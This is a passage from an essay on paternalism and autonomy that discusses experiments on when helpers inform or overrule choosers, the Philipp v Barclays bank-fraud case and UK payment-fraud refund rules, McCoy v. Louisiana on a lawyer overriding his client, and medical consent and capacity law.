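Other countries show a similar overall pattern. For *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries. They found that people overall preferred soft to hard paternalism, though views varied strikingly between and within countries. This preference was stronger where people had more economic security and a stronger democratic history, so the American percentages shouldn't be taken as a fixed feature of human psychology.

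Support for informing people does not imply support for nudging them. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) ran online experiments in three countries and found that most participants accepted soft government interventions, but a substantial proportion opposed them and wanted the government just to provide information.

### What choosers want for themselves

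Helpers' attitudes don't show whether mistaken people want to be corrected, so Björn Bartling and Krishna Srinivasan designed an experiment that asks both groups. *Paternalistic Interventions* (2024) describes their plan to recruit 4,000 American choosers and pair each with a helper. Each chooser picks one of two bonuses, one of which is displayed obscurely, making it easy to pick the smaller by mistake. The chooser then says whether they want the helper to intervene.

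For some choosers, intervening means that the helper tells them which bonus is larger and lets them revise their choice. For others, the helper overrules them and picks the larger bonus. The experiment also varies how much the chooser's wishes count:

- In the first version, the helper never learns whether the chooser wants an intervention. The plan assigned 500 pairs to this version with informing and 500 with overruling.
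- In the second, the helper learns what the chooser wants but can ignore it. The plan assigned 750 pairs to each kind of intervention.
- In the third, the chooser has a right to withhold consent, and a refusal means that the chooser's own pick stands. This version also has 750 pairs for each kind of intervention.

In *Paternalistic interventions*, Bartling and Srinivasan (2025) found that choosers preferred being informed to being overruled, and helpers were also more willing to inform than to overrule. Choosers wanted more help when they thought they were prone to error, and helpers offered more when they thought choosers were prone to error. Giving choosers the right to withhold consent made them more likely to want an intervention.

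The effect of the consent right is hard to explain by money alone. Overruling gives the chooser the larger bonus, and informing lets them switch to it. Once a chooser has accepted, the helper has the same options whether or not the chooser could have refused. Choosers seem to mind an intervention less when they can prevent it. Bartling and Srinivasan interpret their results, together with participants' written explanations, as evidence that interventions burden both the people who receive them and the people who make them, particularly when the interventions infringe on autonomy.

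This fits Enoch's idea of sovereignty, or having the last word. A chooser who agrees to be overruled has decided who will make the choice, while one who can't refuse has only expressed a wish. It also suggests that getting permission in advance would make silent substitution more acceptable. A regular passenger might tell her driver, "If I ever get the station wrong, just take me to the right one." If he then goes south without telling her, he is following her standing instruction.

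Few people will think to give such an instruction, though. Unlike the taxi passenger, choosers in this experiment had a reason to doubt themselves, because they could see that one bonus was hard to read. People who feel less prone to error want less help, so those most confident in their mistakes may be the least likely to ask for correction in advance, and the driver shouldn't treat the passenger's silence as a refusal.

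Groll's proposed right against unauthorized help also depends on what people implicitly authorize. If most people welcome information and resent being overruled, a helper has better grounds for assuming permission to inform this passenger than to overrule them, though a survey can't prove that this passenger has authorized either. The experiments don't address whether such a right exists, which is a moral question.

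### Does knowing the odds earn people more freedom?

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested whether helpers, like Mill, are more willing to interfere when someone doesn't know the facts. The helpers were students who knew a lottery's odds. They could let a chooser decide between the lottery and a guaranteed sum, or impose one of the two.

In the first experiment, with 300 helpers, the chooser would see between zero and 1,000 sample draws from the lottery, or learn its exact odds. Helpers intervened less often as the chooser's information improved. In a second experiment, with 600 helpers, 22.0 percent imposed an option on a chooser who knew nothing about the odds, compared with 7.7 percent when the chooser knew them exactly.

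Most helpers let the chooser decide even when the chooser was uninformed, and a few overrode a chooser who was fully informed. Those few look like hard paternalists, although some may have misunderstood the task.

The second experiment also included a chooser who didn't know the odds but had already said what they would choose at various possible odds. The researchers told the helper which option this chooser preferred at the true odds. This is very close to telling the helper the informed request, and on Mill's view a helper who intervenes should follow it. Grossmann (2026) reports in *Protection from oneself?* that helpers took the chooser's preference into account but gave their own preferences roughly as much weight.

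Helpers also favoured the safe sum more than their own or the chooser's preferences would explain. When both people preferred the safe sum, the helper imposed it in 79.6 percent of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, the helper imposed the lottery in only 52.2 percent. Grossmann suggests that people see some options as objectively more reasonable, even when they wouldn't choose them for themselves. Helpers may also worry more about being blamed for a stranger's loss than for a missed win.

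In a simple model in Grossmann's paper, a helper's own taste can affect the decision to speak. The helper gives weight φ to their own preference and 1 − φ to the chooser's. An outcome scores 1 if both prefer it, φ if only the helper does, 1 − φ if only the chooser does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose the helper prefers the safe sum and φ is 0.3. The score falls from 1 to 0 if a chooser who would want the safe sum takes the lottery by mistake, but only from 0.7 to 0.3 if a chooser who would want the lottery takes the safe sum by mistake.

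The helper minds the second mistake less because it leads to the option the helper prefers. If φ were above 0.5, the helper would welcome that mistake and have a reason not to correct it, like the taxi driver who doesn't correct one of his passenger's mistakes because it gets him a higher fare. Grossmann calls keeping people uninformed for such a reason "paternalism by omission".

About 3.3 percent of helpers appeared to use information strategically to justify an intervention. Most gave the chooser information when they could, whether or not they could also impose an option afterwards. The minority who withheld it were more likely to intervene, and they tended to believe that the chooser's mistakes would favour the option they themselves preferred.

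Giving choosers time had less effect than giving them facts. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2025) studied a risky decision made either at once or after a day. Choosers could open boxes containing $20 each, but one box held a bomb that would wipe out their winnings. Helpers could limit how many boxes choosers opened and make them wait. According to Grossmann's later summary, about 40 percent of helpers imposed the wait on top of a limit, and helpers didn't relax the limit when choosers had longer to think. Choosers learned nothing about the bomb's location by waiting a day, whereas the gatekeeper's delay gives an interpreter time to arrive.

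### When the helper has to guess

Outside the laboratory, helpers rarely know what the other person would prefer if informed. In *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), helpers decided which payments a stranger could choose from, some sooner and some later. When the stranger could get €15 by waiting, 31 percent of helpers withheld an alternative that paid €4 sooner and €2 later. A person who needs money today could have a good reason to take the €4 early and give up €13 later, even if that choice may look like a mistake.

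Grossmann, who worked on the experiment as a student assistant, reports that helpers thought the restriction benefited the strangers in 65 percent of the cases where they removed options. Patient helpers imposed stricter limits and overestimated how patient the strangers were. Such a helper could impose their own preferences while sincerely claiming to carry out the request the stranger would make if informed.

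The third of Americans who would impose the $4 knew that the chooser would want it if informed. If they had to guess what the chooser would want, some would impose an option that the chooser would reject even with the correct odds. A helper who tells the chooser the odds doesn't need to know how the chooser feels about risk, because the chooser can apply their own preference.

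## A bank that obeyed a deceived customer

In the lottery experiments, telling the chooser the correct odds was certain to correct the mistake. But when a detective warned music teacher Fiona Philipp and her husband in March 2018 that somebody was defrauding them, they didn't believe it. Over the next eight days, Mrs Philipp had Barclays Bank send £700,000, most of the couple's life savings, to accounts that criminals controlled. She later sued the bank for carrying out her instructions.

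The fraud had begun in February with phone calls to her husband Robin, a retired doctor. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the caller claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, and to be investigating a fraud at a firm that held Dr Philipp's savings. He said the couple had to move their money to "safe accounts". One call appeared to come from the National Crime Agency's number, and another from the detective's mobile.

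On 5 March, the day of the detective's visit, Dr Philipp moved £950,000 into his wife's Barclays account. On 10 March the couple went to a branch, where she asked to send £400,000 to a petroleum company's account in the United Arab Emirates. He falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the company before. Three days later she asked to send £300,000 to a second company in the Emirates. Both times the bank phoned her to check that she wanted to go ahead, and she said she did.

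The police visited again on 15 March, without success, and the next day they alerted the bank, which froze the account. On 19 March Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000. When the bank refused, the couple phoned its fraud department and invented a contract that they would lose unless the money went that day. They accepted the truth only after a third police visit on 26 March.

Mrs Philipp asked Barclays to send her money abroad because she mistakenly believed this would keep it safe. Had she known it was going to a thief, she would almost certainly have asked the bank not to send it. But when Barclays made the two payments, it knew less about her mistake than a taxi driver who knows the right station knows about his passenger's. The bank could at most have suspected fraud, so the courts had to decide whether suspicion would have obliged it to hold the money back.

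### When the person giving the order is the thief

Mrs Philipp's lawyers relied on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a 1988 case. Barclays had lent a company called Quincecare the money to buy four chemist's shops. The company's chairman, Harry Stiller, stole the money by ordering the bank to send it to a firm of solicitors, who passed it on to an account in the United States on his instructions. When Barclays demanded repayment of the loan, the company replied that the bank should not have obeyed Stiller.

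The judge held that a bank must not carry out an order while it has reasonable grounds to believe the order is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's funds. The company lost because Barclays had no such grounds for suspecting Stiller. Lawyers came to call the rule the *Quincecare duty*. In a later case, an investment bank ignored obvious signs that a company's sole shareholder was defrauding the company, and the bank had to compensate it.

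In 2022 the Court of Appeal thought the same duty might protect Mrs Philipp. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2022), by Lord Justice Birss, reasons in three steps:

1. A bank that makes a payment for a customer acts as the customer's agent, and the customer is the principal.
2. If the bank knows that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's money, it is liable for paying.
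3. If the bank doesn't know this, but the circumstances would make an ordinary prudent banker suspicious, it must hold off and make inquiries.

Birss thought this reasoning applied equally whether the order came from a dishonest chairman or a deceived customer. Barclays argued that even if it had known for certain that a fraudster was deceiving Mrs Philipp, its only duty to her would still have been to pay, although money-laundering rules would have stopped it in practice. Birss rejected this argument, under which the bank would have had to help rob its own customer.

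Barclays also objected that banks make too many payments a day to question them. Birss answered that the duty depends on ordinary banking practice. It could require a cashier to question an unprecedented £400,000 transfer to a foreign petroleum company without slowing down millions of small payments. He quoted an earlier judge who had set the threshold at "a serious or real possibility" of fraud, even if fraud was less likely than not. That threshold is sensible for pausing to ask a question but far too low for replacing the customer's decision.

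The Court of Appeal sent the case for trial. A trial would also have had to consider whether questions from the bank would have made any difference, because Barclays argued that the couple trusted neither the bank nor the police and would have gone ahead anyway.

### Why a deceived customer is different

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2023. Lord Leggatt, who wrote its judgment, kept the Quincecare duty but explained it differently. A company that lets its chairman operate its bank account doesn't authorise him to steal from it. So when Stiller ordered the payment, he seemed to be giving the company's order but wasn't. A bank can usually rely on the authority a person appears to have, but not if there are signs of dishonesty that would lead a reasonable banker to check with the customer.

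Leggatt illustrated the point with Sir Harold Reckitt, who gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, the power to sign cheques on his account while Reckitt was abroad. Reckitt told his bank that this power was "without restriction". Terrington used it to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held in 1929 that he had no authority to do so, and one judge remarked that it would be "beyond the limits even of romance" for a client to show such self-sacrificing trust.

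Mrs Philipp, by contrast, was the customer. The bank didn't need to check whether the order was hers, because she had given it in person and confirmed it by phone. Her lawyers argued that she hadn't "really intended" to send money to criminals. Leggatt replied that an intention based on a false belief is still real, even when someone's lies caused the belief. This fits the ordinary view that someone waiting on an empty platform does want to take the F train, even though the line is closed. The deceit gave Mrs Philipp a claim against the fraudster, but it didn't cancel her order to the bank.

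On Leggatt's account, the Quincecare duty therefore requires a bank only to check that the customer made the request, not to save the customer from losses they wouldn't want.

Leggatt also denied that a bank's duty of care can conflict with its duty to obey. The duty of care governs how a bank carries out an order that is unclear or leaves it some choice, so it can't be a reason to refuse a clear one. He thought Parliament and regulators should decide whether banks should pay for their customers' losses to fraud. They can consult widely and write rules with limits and exceptions, which a court deciding one customer's claim can't do.

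### Where interpretation ends

In agency law, an agent has to interpret an instruction before obeying it. An agent who honestly and reasonably misreads an unclear instruction isn't at fault. But if the ambiguity is obvious and there is time, the agent may have to ask what the principal meant. In a case from the 1920s, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The UK Supreme Court cites the case for the principle that a bank may have to query an apparent slip, although the House of Lords eventually found that this bank had done nothing wrong.

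Suppose Maya owes £6,000 to her roofer, Hill Roofing. She tells her bank to "pay Hill Roofing", but she has saved two accounts under that name. The bank doesn't know which one she means, so it should ask her. Once it pays whichever account she picks, it has interpreted her instruction and obeyed it.

Now suppose Maya gives the bank an account number from an invoice that a fraudster has altered to show his own account. The roofer uses the same bank, so a clerk can see that the roofer's account has a different number. The clerk reasons that Maya obviously wants to pay her roofer, and sends the money to the roofer's account.

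UK payment regulations treat a bank as having paid correctly if it follows the details that identify the payee's account. For a bank transfer, Maya's instruction is therefore to pay the account with the number she gave. The clerk could call sending the money elsewhere interpretation, because the name and the number point to different accounts, but it would be disobedience. In this it differs from Donnellan's order to bring "the book on the table" when the book is beside the table, where fetching the right book is obedience. In principle the bank can't charge Maya for a payment she didn't authorise, even if it went to the person she wanted to pay.

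The clerk seems to have saved Maya £6,000, but could be wrong. The roofer may have opened a new account elsewhere or asked Maya to pay his supplier directly. If the clerk phones her instead, she can check with the roofer before any money moves.

### Telling the customer before paying

The law already has a test that looks much like the informed request. In *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales*, an Australian case from 1978, Justice McGarvie imagined a carrier who has orders to leave goods on a factory's loading platform but arrives to find the factory on fire and the platform about to burn. Nobody would expect the carrier to obey. McGarvie concluded that a bank shouldn't carry out an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customers wouldn't want it to "if they were aware of the circumstances known to the bank".

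McGarvie's test covers when a bank should not pay, but not what it should do next. Leggatt, who didn't decide whether the test was correct, described a use for it that leaves the decision with the customer. He said that if the police reliably inform a bank that a fraudster has tricked a customer, it may be right for the bank to tell her and ask whether she still wants to pay before it sends the money. *Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud* (2023), from 39 Essex Chambers, says a bank in that position may well have a duty to do this, but notes that the Supreme Court left the question open. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the law, sets out a more general duty for agents to give principals the facts they would want.

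None of this helped Mrs Philipp, because the test applies only if the bank knows something that the customer doesn't. Her lawyers said the bank should have noticed the size of the payments, their destination and the unfamiliar companies. Leggatt pointed out that she knew all these things. He found that until the police called on 16 March, the bank had no important information about the payments that she lacked.

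This argument seems too hasty as a general rule. A customer can know every detail of her payment without knowing that the details fit a common pattern of fraud. Her bank may have seen that pattern hundreds of times and could tell her about it. This objection is weaker in Mrs Philipp's own case, because a detective had already told her something more specific and she had ignored it.

Barclays could refuse the third payment because its terms allowed it to decline an instruction it reasonably thought was connected to fraud. Leggatt stressed that the term gave the bank a right to refuse, not a duty. Without such a term, refusing can be risky even for a well-meaning bank. In a New Zealand case, a bank held back a payment because it reasonably believed that paying would assist in a breach of trust. No evidence of wrongdoing emerged, and the bank had no defence when its customer sued.

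The Supreme Court let Mrs Philipp continue with one smaller claim. She reported the fraud on 27 March, but Barclays didn't try to recall the money until 31 May. Before her report, the bank had no authority to reverse payments that she still wanted. The court thought that after her report, the staff should arguably have asked whether she wanted them to try to recall the money, and that she would surely have said yes.

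### Moving the loss

By the time of the judgment, Parliament had passed a law requiring banks to refund many victims of this kind of crime. The industry calls it *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, because the victims authorise the payments. The refund rules took effect on 7 October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, explains that the sending and receiving banks split the refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank may deduct up to £100.

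The rules don't cover international payments, so they wouldn't have helped Mrs Philipp. If her two payments had stayed within Britain and formed a single claim, the £85,000 limit would have covered about 12 percent of her loss.

A refund compensates the victim without giving the bank any new power over the decision to pay. Maya can still send £6,000 to the fraudster, but the two banks will probably bear most of the cost, so both have a reason to prevent the payment. Receiving banks generally paid nothing under an earlier voluntary scheme, so they now have much more reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use. Closing such an account protects Maya without overriding her decision.

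Her own bank can respond by giving clearer warnings, but it may also refuse more payments, including legitimate ones. Like the helpers in the experiments who preferred the safe sum, the bank is biased towards caution, in its case because its own money is at stake.

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam. It can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The PSR (2026) reports that, in the first 18 months, banks rejected only 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer hadn't taken enough care. Under the rules, a customer who decides to pay after a warning doesn't automatically bear the loss. This seems fair when a skilled fraudster has prepared the victim to distrust the warning.

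Victims got back 88 percent of the money they lost in the scams that the rules cover, but the PSR has found no sign that refunds made customers reckless, as some people had predicted they would.

It is less clear how much fraud the rules prevent. The PSR, summarising Frontier's findings, puts the reduction at £73 million and nearly 35,000 scams a year. Yet total losses from authorised push payment fraud rose 19 percent to £576.4 million in 2025, according to Payment Expert (2026). Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts them at £316 million for the first half of 2026, up 22 percent on a year earlier.

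Both totals come from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, and include payments that the refund rules don't cover. The rules could therefore be reducing one part of the problem even as the overall problem grows. UK Finance also points out that Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid, rather than when the bank closed the claim. Victims of romance and investment scams may take months to realise they were deceived, so the most recent scams may be missing from Frontier's data. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds are important but aren't stopping the fraud, and calls for tougher duties for social media companies.

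### Four days to change someone's mind

Another change gives banks more time to reach the customer. The RPC, a committee that reviews the government's impact assessments, explains that a payment must normally arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is acting dishonestly. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says the delay is for contacting the customer or others, such as the police, and should last no longer than that takes. It adds that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious.

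If the bank delays the payment, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything it needs from her, according to the law firm EMM Legal. It must also cover any interest or charges she incurs because of the delay. The law permits banks to delay payments but doesn't require them to, as the FCA noted when it consulted on the guidance.

If Mrs Philipp's £300,000 payment on Tuesday 13 March had been a domestic one under today's rules, and the bank had found good grounds for suspicion, it could have held the money for four business days, until the end of Monday 19 March. The police contacted the bank on Friday 16 March, so their warning would have arrived while the money was still in her account.

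But the delay would have ended a week before she accepted that she was a victim, on the Monday when she was in her branch trying to send even more money abroad. The bank would then have had to pay or use its contractual right to refuse, because a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment.

Refusing might not have protected her for long. Firms that responded to the FCA's consultation warned that customers who trust a fraudster may send the money through another bank. They asked whether a bank could use the delay to try to talk the customer out of paying, and the FCA confirmed that it could.

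## A lawyer whose client would not be persuaded

Robert McCoy didn't believe his lawyer, just as the Philipps didn't believe the detective who told them about the fraud. The detective had no power to make the Philipps' decision for them, but McCoy's lawyer went ahead without his client's agreement.

In May 2008, the mother, stepfather and son of McCoy's estranged wife were shot dead in Bossier City, Louisiana. Prosecutors charged McCoy and sought the death penalty. He insisted that he had been in another state and that corrupt police had killed the victims when a drug deal went wrong. A court-appointed commission found him competent to stand trial.

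McCoy's parents hired a lawyer, Larry English, who thought the evidence against their son was overwhelming. Justice Samuel Alito later listed that evidence in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. McCoy's mother-in-law had called emergency services and screamed his first name moments before a gunshot. When police arrested him in Idaho, he had the murder weapon. Two of his friends testified that he had confessed to killing at least one of the victims.

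English believed that if he denied all this, the jury would stop trusting him and ignore his later plea to spare McCoy's life. He planned to admit the killings and argue that McCoy's mental state had prevented him from forming the intent that first-degree murder requires. McCoy was furious and told him not to. Two days before the trial, McCoy tried to dismiss English, but the judge refused to allow it. English then told the jury, "my client committed three murders." McCoy testified that he was innocent. The jury convicted him and returned three death verdicts.

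This wasn't silent substitution, because English told McCoy his plan in advance. He heard McCoy's decision after being told and overrode it.

### Why McCoy won a new trial

In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that English had no right to do this. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg based the ruling on the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the assistance of a lawyer. Quoting an earlier judgment, she wrote that "an assistant, however expert, is still an assistant." The lawyer manages the trial, but the client decides whether to plead guilty, testify or appeal. The court held that the client also decides whether to maintain their innocence, because that choice concerns the aim of the defence rather than how to conduct it.

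Ginsburg suggested that a client might refuse to admit guilt even if he agreed with his lawyer about the evidence. He might dread the shame of admitting that he killed members of his family, or he might think life in prison is not worth living and prefer any chance of going free.

Some made-up numbers show when the second reason would matter. Let acquittal score 1, execution 0, and life in prison *L*. Suppose that denying the killings gives a 1 percent chance of acquittal and, after a conviction, a 20 percent chance of a life sentence. Admitting them rules out acquittal but gives a 50 percent chance of a life sentence. Denial then scores 0.01 + 0.198*L* and admission scores 0.5*L*, so admission is better whenever *L* is above about 0.03. Most people who accepted these odds would admit the killings, but someone who thought prison barely better than death would not. If McCoy put his chance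 of acquittal at 50 percent, denial would score 0.5 + 0.1*L*, so denial would be better however he felt about prison.

So McCoy's refusal may well have rested on a mistaken premise about the jury. But he also believed he was innocent, and the court noted that English didn't doubt his sincerity. If English had been able to correct only McCoy's view of the odds, McCoy might still have refused to let his own lawyer call him a killer. To find McCoy's informed request, English would also have had to imagine him knowing that he had killed three people, and it is hard to say what McCoy would have asked for then.

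The court distinguished McCoy's case from *Florida v. Nixon*, a 2004 case in which a lawyer had also admitted his client's guilt. Nixon was mostly unresponsive when his lawyer explained the plan, and neither approved nor protested. The court had let his lawyer act on a professional guess about what was best for him. English had no need to guess, because McCoy had objected at every opportunity.

A defendant who complains about his lawyer's errors must normally show that they harmed his case, but McCoy didn't have to. The court held that the violation was complete once the trial judge let English take over the decision. In the rough calculation about Fred's boxes, a better result could outweigh the penalty for overriding someone, but under the court's ruling it could not excuse overriding McCoy.

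Alito, writing for the three dissenters, replied that English had never admitted that McCoy was guilty of first-degree murder. English had admitted only that McCoy killed the victims, which was one element of the crime, and had contested the other, McCoy's intent. McCoy's new lawyers accepted that English didn't have to support the alibi, but said he could have ignored who fired the gun and argued only about intent. Alito thought a constitutional right shouldn't depend on so small a difference in what the lawyer said. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* reports that he called the right "a rare plant that blooms every decade or so". The majority, however, pointed to similar disputes in Colorado, Delaware and Kansas within the previous twenty years.

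Alito may be right that leaving out the admission wouldn't have saved McCoy. But McCoy had forbidden the admission, and English could have left it out without telling the jury anything he believed to be false.

### What American lawyers owe a mistaken client

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for US lawyers, supported McCoy. It publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt into binding rules. Ginsburg cited Rule 1.2, under which a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and consult the client about how to pursue them.

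Suppose Ines is suing her builder over a leaking roof, and the builder offers $60,000 to settle. She tells her lawyer to refuse because she remembers signing a ten-year guarantee. The lawyer has the signed contract, which contains only a two-year guarantee that has expired.

Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain matters well enough for his client to make informed decisions, so he has to tell her about the contract. Rule 2.1 also requires him to give candid advice, even if she won't like it. He could say that she has only a 10 percent chance of winning $200,000, and that with a ten-year guarantee it would be 80 percent.

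The official commentary on Rule 1.4 lets a lawyer delay passing on information if the client would probably react imprudently to hearing it immediately. Its example is a psychiatric diagnosis, when the psychiatrist thinks hearing it would harm the client. A lawyer may not withhold information for his own convenience, so Ines's lawyer can't keep quiet about the contract to avoid an argument. When the lawyer tells the client also matters. The majority in McCoy's case wrote that English told McCoy the plan two weeks before the scheduled trial, but Alito wrote that it was about eight months before, which would have given McCoy a real chance to find another lawyer.

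Suppose Ines replies that the builder gave her the ten-year guarantee on a separate sheet. Her lawyer should ask her to look for it, and he should demand the builder's own records. If he thinks there is a probability *p* that they can produce the sheet, going to trial is worth $20,000 + $140,000*p* on average, before costs. That is less than the offer if *p* is below about 29 percent. So if she cares only about the average payout, he should advise her to settle once he is about 71 percent sure that they can't produce the sheet.

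The lawyer can't accept the offer for his client, however sure he is that she should take it, because Rule 1.2 leaves that decision to her. If she still refuses, he can take the case to trial as long as it isn't frivolous, but he can't tell the court that a ten-year guarantee exists if he knows it doesn't.

He may also be able to withdraw. Rule 1.16 allows this if it won't seriously harm the client's interests, or if the client insists on a course he fundamentally disagrees with. He may need the court's permission, and he must take reasonable steps to protect her, such as giving her notice and handing over her papers. Withdrawal frees him from arguing a case he thinks is hopeless, but it doesn't correct her mistake, and her next lawyer may take months to discover it. English asked the judge to release him if McCoy found another lawyer, but the judge ordered him to stay.

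Rule 1.14 covers clients whose ability to make considered decisions is diminished. The lawyer must keep the relationship as normal as possible, but may take protective action, such as asking a court to appoint a guardian, if the client faces substantial harm and can't adequately look after their own interests. Ines's bad memory for contracts wouldn't justify protective action. She can explain how she reached a decision and appreciate its consequences, which are two of the abilities the commentary lists for lawyers to consider.

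A lawyer can keep arguing with a client without disrespecting her. The former public defender Andrea Lyon told the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Report* that she had sometimes pushed clients towards a strategy, "but there is a difference between pushing and overriding."

### Hearing the truth without believing it

Ines's lawyer told her about the contract so that she could make an informed decision instead of a mistaken one. If she doesn't believe her lawyer, she makes the same decision for the same mistaken reason. *Premature consent and patient duties*, a paper on medical consent, discusses a distinction from Davis that fits her case. A person *has been informed* of something if someone has disclosed it and she understands it, but she *is informed* only if she also believes it. Doctors generally fulfill their duty to disclose once the patient understands, though the bioethicist Ruth Faden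 and colleagues thought that some false beliefs matter so much that a doctor must try to dispel them.

This is a problem for soft paternalists such as Feinberg, who would inform people and then respect any voluntary choice they make. If ignorance made the walker's choice to cross the bridge involuntary before the keeper warned him, the choice seems just as involuntary after a warning he doesn't believe, since he still doesn't want to fall into the river.

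One answer is that a false belief can make permission defective but can't turn a refusal into permission. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* argues that some beliefs must probably be true for a decision to count as autonomous. For example, a man can't autonomously choose a vasectomy if he doesn't know that it will make him infertile. If the surgeon tells him this and he doesn't believe it, the surgeon shouldn't operate, even if the man signs the form. But if he refuses a vasectomy because he wrongly believes it would make him blind, the surgeon still has no permission to operate.

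This explains why McCoy's refusal, even if badly mistaken, could bar English from admitting the killings on his behalf. It also explains why McCoy couldn't require English to argue that the police had committed them.

The answer is less satisfying in the bridge case, where the walker will die if the keeper does nothing. Most people would probably grab him if the beam was about to break. If the keeper can hold him for a few seconds and point out the rot, the walker can see it for himself. English had nothing comparable to show McCoy, who thought that even his lawyer and the trial judge had joined the plot against him.

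An adviser should also consider what the client's disbelief is based on. Ines was in the room when she signed, so her memory of another sheet is some evidence that it exists. McCoy knew where he had been on the night of the killings and English didn't, but English could learn little from McCoy's denial, because a guilty man would probably deny the killings too.

Even well-founded confidence wouldn't make it safe for lawyers to override their clients as a general practice. Suppose a hundred lawyers are each 95 percent sure that their client is guilty, and about 95 of them are right. If they all admit guilt against their clients' wishes, about five innocent people will hear their own lawyer tell a jury that they killed someone. Lawyers who only urge their clients to admit guilt can be wrong just as often, but an innocent client can refuse.

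### Should patients' beliefs have to be rational?

In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997), Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argue that information matters because it helps people hold true beliefs, and that people also need to reason well to reach them. They think an autonomous choice needn't be rational but should rest on rational beliefs. On this view, a patient who knows that an operation would cure him but refuses it because he hates hospitals could be making an autonomous choice, while one who refuses because he irrationally believes that surgeons are poisoning people is not.

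Their main example is Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse life-saving blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them. According to *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (Bock, 2012), Savulescu and Momeyer call these beliefs irrational because they don't respond to evidence about the Bible's history and are inconsistent. Witnesses refuse blood, for instance, but Christians drink the "blood" of Jesus at communion. Yet Savulescu and Momeyer infer from this a duty to help patients think more rationally, which is much easier to accept than a licence to transfuse them by force.

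Bock replies that Witnesses regard communion wine as only a symbol of blood, so the practice doesn't contradict the ban. He also asks what evidence could change their minds, and suggests it might have to come from God or the afterlife. He adds that few patients of any kind have tested their beliefs against rival views, so requiring this would disqualify most of them. He concludes that competence should be enough for informed consent. His supporting argument that respectable theories can be inconsistent too is weaker. He cites the wave-particle duality of light, but quantum theory describes both kinds of behaviour without contradiction.

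Bock also cites Kate McMahon-Parkes, who argues that doctors aren't qualified to judge whether religious beliefs are rational. This seems right for the Witnesses. A Witness may accept that she will die without a transfusion, and then she isn't wrong about anything within her doctor's expertise.

A patient called Betty is harder to defend. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* bases her on a real clinical case. She has early cervical cancer, and surgery would almost certainly cure her. She refuses because she doesn't believe she has cancer. She feels well, and she thinks people with cancer feel ill and lose weight. Racial prejudice also stops her from trusting her doctor, who is black. Her disbelief concerns a medical fact, and the reason she gives is poor, since early cervical cancer often causes no symptoms.

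Savulescu and Momeyer's advice fits Betty's case. Her doctor could explain that patients often feel well at this stage, show her the test results, and arrange a second opinion. None of this requires operating on her against her will, and Bock could accept it too. If she still says no, the two sides disagree about whether her refusal is autonomous. But on Savulescu and Momeyer's view, many ordinary refusals would not be autonomous either, and doctors would be judging their patients' reasoning whenever a patient disagreed.

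### Being wrong and lacking capacity

The law in England and Wales avoids some of this difficulty by asking whether a patient is *able* to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. An unwise decision alone doesn't show that they lack capacity.

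In 2023, a judge applied this test to Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with an incurable mitochondrial disease. She was in intensive care but fully conscious. Her doctors thought she was dying and proposed palliative care. She blamed long COVID for her breathing problems, hoped for experimental treatment in North America, and said she wanted to "die trying to live". Two psychiatrists assessed her, and neither found any mental illness. The judge still ruled, weeks before she died, that she lacked capacity, because a patient who didn't believe her doctors couldn't use or weigh what they told her.

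The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in 2024. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* quotes Lady Justice King's explanation of how the error arose. An earlier judge had written that people don't understand information unless they believe it, but the older judgment he relied on said only that disbelief *may* show an inability to decide. Disbelief is therefore relevant to capacity but doesn't settle it. Otherwise, a patient could be found to lack capacity just because she disagreed with her doctors.

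Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore (2025) give further reasons for caution in *Wish to die trying to live*. They argue that people partly choose their beliefs, and that a belief shaped by hope can express a patient's values. This is a doubtful defence of the belief, since wanting to live doesn't make a treatment more likely to work. Their observation that Sudiksha's family shared her view is more persuasive. Nobody suggested that her relatives' minds were impaired, so the view they shared was poor evidence that hers was.

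They add that even if Sudiksha had capacity, she could only refuse treatment, not insist on it. Her doctors could in principle have stopped dialysis they thought had no prospect of success, though they would have had little legal precedent for doing so against her wishes.

Courts don't always separate capacity from good reasoning. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* points to cases of patients with anorexia who refused food, in which judges treated the refusal as a sign of incapacity because it seemed irrational. A judge may have good medical grounds for finding incapacity, but needs some evidence of impairment beyond the refusal itself.

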